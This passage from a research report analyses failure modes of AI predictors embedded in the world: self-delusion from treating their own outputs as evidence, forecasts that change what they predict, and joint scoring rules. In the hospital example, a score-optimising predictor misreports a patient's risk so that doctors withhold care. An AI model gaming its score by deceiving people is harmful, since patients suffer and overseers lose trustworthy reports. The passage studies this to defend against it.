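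They call one of these an auto-suggestive delusion, following earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. Imagine an expert trader who always knows whether a share is about to rise or fall, and buys or sells accordingly. A model learns from records of the trades and profits, but not of what the trader knew. It correctly learns that every purchase made a profit. If rises and falls are equally common, it gives buying and selling a probability of one half each. When the model then trades by sampling from those probabilities, it still predicts a profit after every purchase, and is wrong half the time.

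Unlike the expert's purchase, the model's purchase isn't evidence that the share will rise. The model needs to distinguish an action it observes from one it produces, much as LawZero's interventions distinguish learning that a figure was published from setting the figure. A similar error can occur when a language model guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell". It then processes its guess as part of the text and continues as though somebody who knew the author had written the name.

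Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. In the training games, experts who knew the code always opened it. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game and five varied, so the model could learn only the ten. After setting the last five at random, it wrongly predicted that the lock would be open. Further training on its own games, with failures labelled, reduced their measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the extra training couldn't supply a code that changed every game.

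The other flaw, predictor-policy incoherence, involves the player's future moves instead of hidden facts. Suppose a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those go on to play two more, so 1/8 of all players win that way. The other half start with a heart and half of those win, which is 1/4 of all players. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

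$$P(\text{diamond} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1/4} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If people ask the model for a winner's first move and sample from its prediction, it starts with a heart two times in three. The prediction is right for random players who won, but a heart is a poor first move for the model, which would have played the other two diamonds correctly after starting with one, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. Sampling this way in effect assumes that the model's later moves will be as random as those of the players it learned from.

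Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. It now wins every game that starts with a diamond and half of those that start with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the same procedure converges to an optimal strategy in any finite game of this type if the model starts by giving every move some chance. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a model that went first and was asked for winning moves scored 0.71 before retraining and 0.83 after two rounds, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

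But keeping only the winning games means selecting a model by what its outputs achieve, which LawZero bans. A predictor trained under the ban could describe perfectly how winners play and still be a mediocre player. Retraining it on only the winning games would make it a good player, but would also make it a system selected for winning. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave such flaws uncorrected to limit what simulated agents can do. It's unclear how safe this would be, because an agent that misjudges the effects of its actions can do harm by accident.

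### Predictors that forecast one another

A predictor's answer can affect the world even if nobody reads it. Suppose a predictor's estimate of a bank's risk is sealed in an envelope, and a rating agency uses a second predictor to guess what the envelope contains. If depositors read the agency's guess, what they read depends on what the first predictor would estimate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that hiding one predictor's answers may not be enough, and suggests asking about worlds that contain no powerful AI systems.

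One way to avoid performative prediction is to ask what would happen under each action that people might take in response, but this gives a predictor that optimises its score a new incentive to lie. Hudson gives the example of a hospital patient who has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Honest forecasts would lead the doctors to provide the care, and the predictor's expected Brier penalty would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it instead reports a 95 per cent risk with extra care, the doctors withhold the care, and its expected penalty for the correct forecast of 90 per cent is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The patient will probably die, and nobody will find out that the forecast for extra care was false. Hudson tries to remedy this with a second predictor.

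Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this for a single predictor if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Hudson's joint scoring rule gives each predictor its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors and the Brier penalty, each one's joint score is the other's penalty minus its own. If both are honest, each scores zero whether or not the patient gets the extra care, so neither gains by influencing the doctors.

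Suppose one predictor forecasts a 95 per cent risk with extra care and the other forecasts 20 per cent. The doctors use the more favorable forecast for each option, so they provide the care. The dishonest predictor's expected penalty is (0.95 − 0.2)² + 0.16, or about 0.72, against 0.16 for its rival, so it loses about 0.56. Hudson proves that honest forecasting is an equilibrium for two or more predictors, and that the decision-maker gets the best option in every equilibrium. Only zero-sum scoring rules like this one can achieve that, so it is unlikely to happen by accident.

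The proofs assume that all the predictors have the true probabilities. If one has no information and always forecasts 50 per cent, its penalty is 0.25 whatever happens, so subtracting that penalty no longer cancels the benefit of an easily predicted outcome. Suppose the doctors average the two forecasts. The informed predictor scores 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 if it is honest. If it instead forecasts a 95 per cent risk with extra care, that option looks slightly worse than the alternative (72.5 per cent against 70), so the doctors reject it. The predictor then scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which again makes lying the better strategy.

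Hudson also tested the idea in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately accounted for how forecasts affected the choice. With an ordinary score, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Joint scoring avoided both problems, and could also stop models that had already learned to steer the choice from doing so.

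A pure predictor wouldn't need joint scoring, because it isn't trying to score well. Training on these scores would conflict with LawZero's ban, since the scores depend on what happened after people acted on the forecasts. The method is better suited to developers who suspect their predictor is trying to score well.

Joint scoring doesn't address the combined effect several honest predictors would have on the world. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their safety properties hold when several Predictors interact. Suppose ten companies each run a Scientist AI that passes its own check if it raises the log-odds of a financial crisis by at most 0.1, and each raises them by the full 0.1. All ten pass, but if their effects add up, the log-odds rise by 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises a 5 per cent risk to about 12.5 per cent.

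### Six candidates for a list

The list proposed here is this report's own. Each problem on it must meet three conditions. It can be stated without giving the predictor a preference. It disappears or becomes less serious for a predictor outside the world, since otherwise it isn't a problem of being inside the world. And it doesn't reduce to another problem on the list.

| Candidate | Needs no preference | Weaker from outside | Separate problem | On the list | Nearest group in 2018 |
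|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that change their subject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decision theory |
| A model that includes the predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | World-models |
| A world larger than the predictor | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | World-models |
| Evidence shaped by past answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None (closest to robust delegation) |
| Stable meaning of questions across retraining | Yes | No | Partly | No | World-models and robust delegation |
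| Goal-directed parts | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | No | Subsystem alignment |

Answers that affect what they predict are the clearest case. The condition for a self-consistent answer, *f*(*p*) = *p*, doesn't depend on which outcome is better. An external predictor doesn't face this problem, because its answers have no effects. Even if a predictor knew everything about its own workings and about the depositors, there would still be three correct answers about the bank.

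A predictor that kept every answer secret would still need a model that includes itself, for example to judge whether its own hardware was faulty. An external predictor has no hardware in the world it describes, so it never faces such questions about that world.

The size of the world is a less certain entry, because an external predictor could be small too. But we can imagine an external predictor of any size, while a computer inside the world has to be smaller than the world and share its energy with everything else. This problem is also separate from the first two. A computer that forecast storms on Jupiter and told nobody would have to leave out most of the planet, even though its heat and its answers would not noticeably affect the storms.

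The harbor example shows why evidence shaped by past answers needs its own entry. The forecasts don't affect the pipes, so the answers haven't changed what they describe. Unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the leak rate. The predictor might understand exactly why the inspector never goes to the harbor and still not know how many leaks are there. An external predictor might also have patchy data, but not because of its own answers.

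The meaning of a question can shift between versions of a predictor. Suppose a city asks each year's predictor how many people will be unemployed, and the newest version has learned a concept of unemployment that includes people who work a few hours a week. This would be a serious problem for the city, but an external predictor that somebody retrained could drift in the same way. An ideal external predictor wouldn't need retraining, but because it is ideal, not because it is outside the world. One version of the problem does depend on the predictor being inside the world, but the first entry already covers it. If insurers start to call a house "high-risk" whenever the predictor gives it more than a 10 per cent chance of flooding, asking whether a house is high-risk becomes a question about the predictor's own answer.

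Goal-directed parts pass the first test because they can have preferences without the whole system having any. The second test is harder to pass, because hostile hypotheses and mesa-optimizers can also arise in a predictor outside the world. The aspects that do depend on the predictor being inside the world are mostly covered by the entries on models that include the predictor and on the size of the world. Developers should still worry about goal-directed parts, which can be dangerous even when the danger has nothing to do with embedding.

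Two problems from earlier in this section are not separate entries either. Asking for success depends on a preference, because somebody has to define success. The delusion behind the trader's mistake doesn't depend on a preference, but it is a failure to model oneself, because it comes from treating one's own output as evidence about the world. When predictors forecast one another, each is part of what the other is forecasting, and its answers may change the other's. Whether LawZero's safety argument still holds when this happens is a question about one design.

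Three of the four entries fit easily into the 2018 groups. The exception is evidence shaped by past answers. Robust delegation is the closest group, because it is also about how one version affects the next, but there the earlier version has goals for its successor. The predictor at the water company has no goals, and it accidentally limits what its successor can learn. An agent in its place might treat the lack of evidence as a reason to explore, which may be why a list written for agents barely covers the problem.

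### Accuracy as the goal

There is a reasonable case for keeping the original list and replacing the goal with accuracy. Nineteen of its 23 problems either need no goal or still make sense after that change. Researchers have worked on many of them for years, and a specific question about logical uncertainty helps them more than a general heading about the size of the world. A shorter list might also give developers false confidence, because people will rarely use a predictor alone. The Scaffold chooses what to release, and users will ask for plans that succeed, so threats, commitments and resistance to correction can return in the larger system.

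The original list is therefore the better guide to the system as a whole. The substitution can mislead when applied to the predictor itself, because accuracy can be either a standard for judging answers or a result to bring about. In the hospital case, a predictor whose goal was a good score would succeed by persuading the doctors to withhold care.

The harbor is a subtler example, because there the goal of accuracy would do some good. An agent that wanted accurate forecasts next year would have a reason to announce 11 per cent for the harbor today when it believed 8, so that the inspector would go there. The company would discover the leaks only because of this lie.

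An honest predictor would report 8 per cent and note that the figure rests on only 25 inspections. The company could then send the inspector to the harbor one day in ten. By the predictor's own estimates, this would reduce the number of leaks found by less than one a year. About 36 visits would find roughly three leaks if the true rate was 8 per cent, and about seven if it was 20. But the predictor has no goal that those visits would serve, so the company has to decide whether the information is worth the loss.
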